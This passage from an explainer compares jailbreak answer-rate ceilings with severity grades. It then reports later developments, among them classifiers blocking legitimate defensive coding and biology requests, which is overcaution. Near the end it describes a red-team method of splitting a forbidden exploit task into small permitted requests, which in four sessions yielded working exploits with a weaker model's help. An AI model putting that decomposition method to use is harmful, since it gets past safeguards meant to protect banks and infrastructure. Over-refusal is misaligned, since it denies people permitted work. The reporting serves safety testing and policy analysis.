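A ceiling such as xAI's former 1-in-20 limit counts every harmful answer equally. Suppose one model answers 40 of 1,000 restricted requests, all with textbook material, and another answers only one, by describing a previously unknown flaw in software that banks use. Their answer rates are 4% and 0.1%, so both meet a 5% ceiling and the second looks 40 times safer, but the second would rank as less safe if answers were graded by their consequences.

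But grades apply only to jailbreaks that someone has found and reported. A developer can measure an answer rate before release, but it has no severity grades for a model that nobody has attacked. A jailbreak's grade also doesn't account for how many other jailbreaks exist or how many people use it, so a thousand attackers using a CJS-2 technique could do more damage than one person using a CJS-3 technique.

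A developer can also use the two measures for different decisions, a ceiling to decide whether to release a model and a grade to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic has committed to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It has not promised to keep the number of jailbreaks below any particular number.

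### What has happened since

Anthropic agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic would also collaborate on future releases. The effects also reached OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

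Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its account of safeguard testing in the September system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, doesn't give the number of HackerOne reports or break them down by severity. Using the new framework, Anthropic writes in that card that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This leaves open whether anyone has found a level 3 jailbreak.

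Anthropic has stopped blocking much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. It allowed Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code when it released the model in July, and Fable 5.1 is allowed to do the same. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, though its classifiers should still block working exploits and searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't visible. If the classifier behaved exactly as before and blocked Amazon's technique at a high rate, some of those blocks would now count as false refusals.

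The safeguards also block fewer legitimate requests than before. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that its biology classifier now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

Outside testers have continued to attack the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of them the testers had split a forbidden task into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as writing a fix or explaining a type of flaw. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with a weaker model's help. Anthropic expects weaker models could do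 about as well by themselves. Even so, a tester who scored Fable 5.1 on each request separately would have recorded almost no failures, because the policy allowed nearly every answer.
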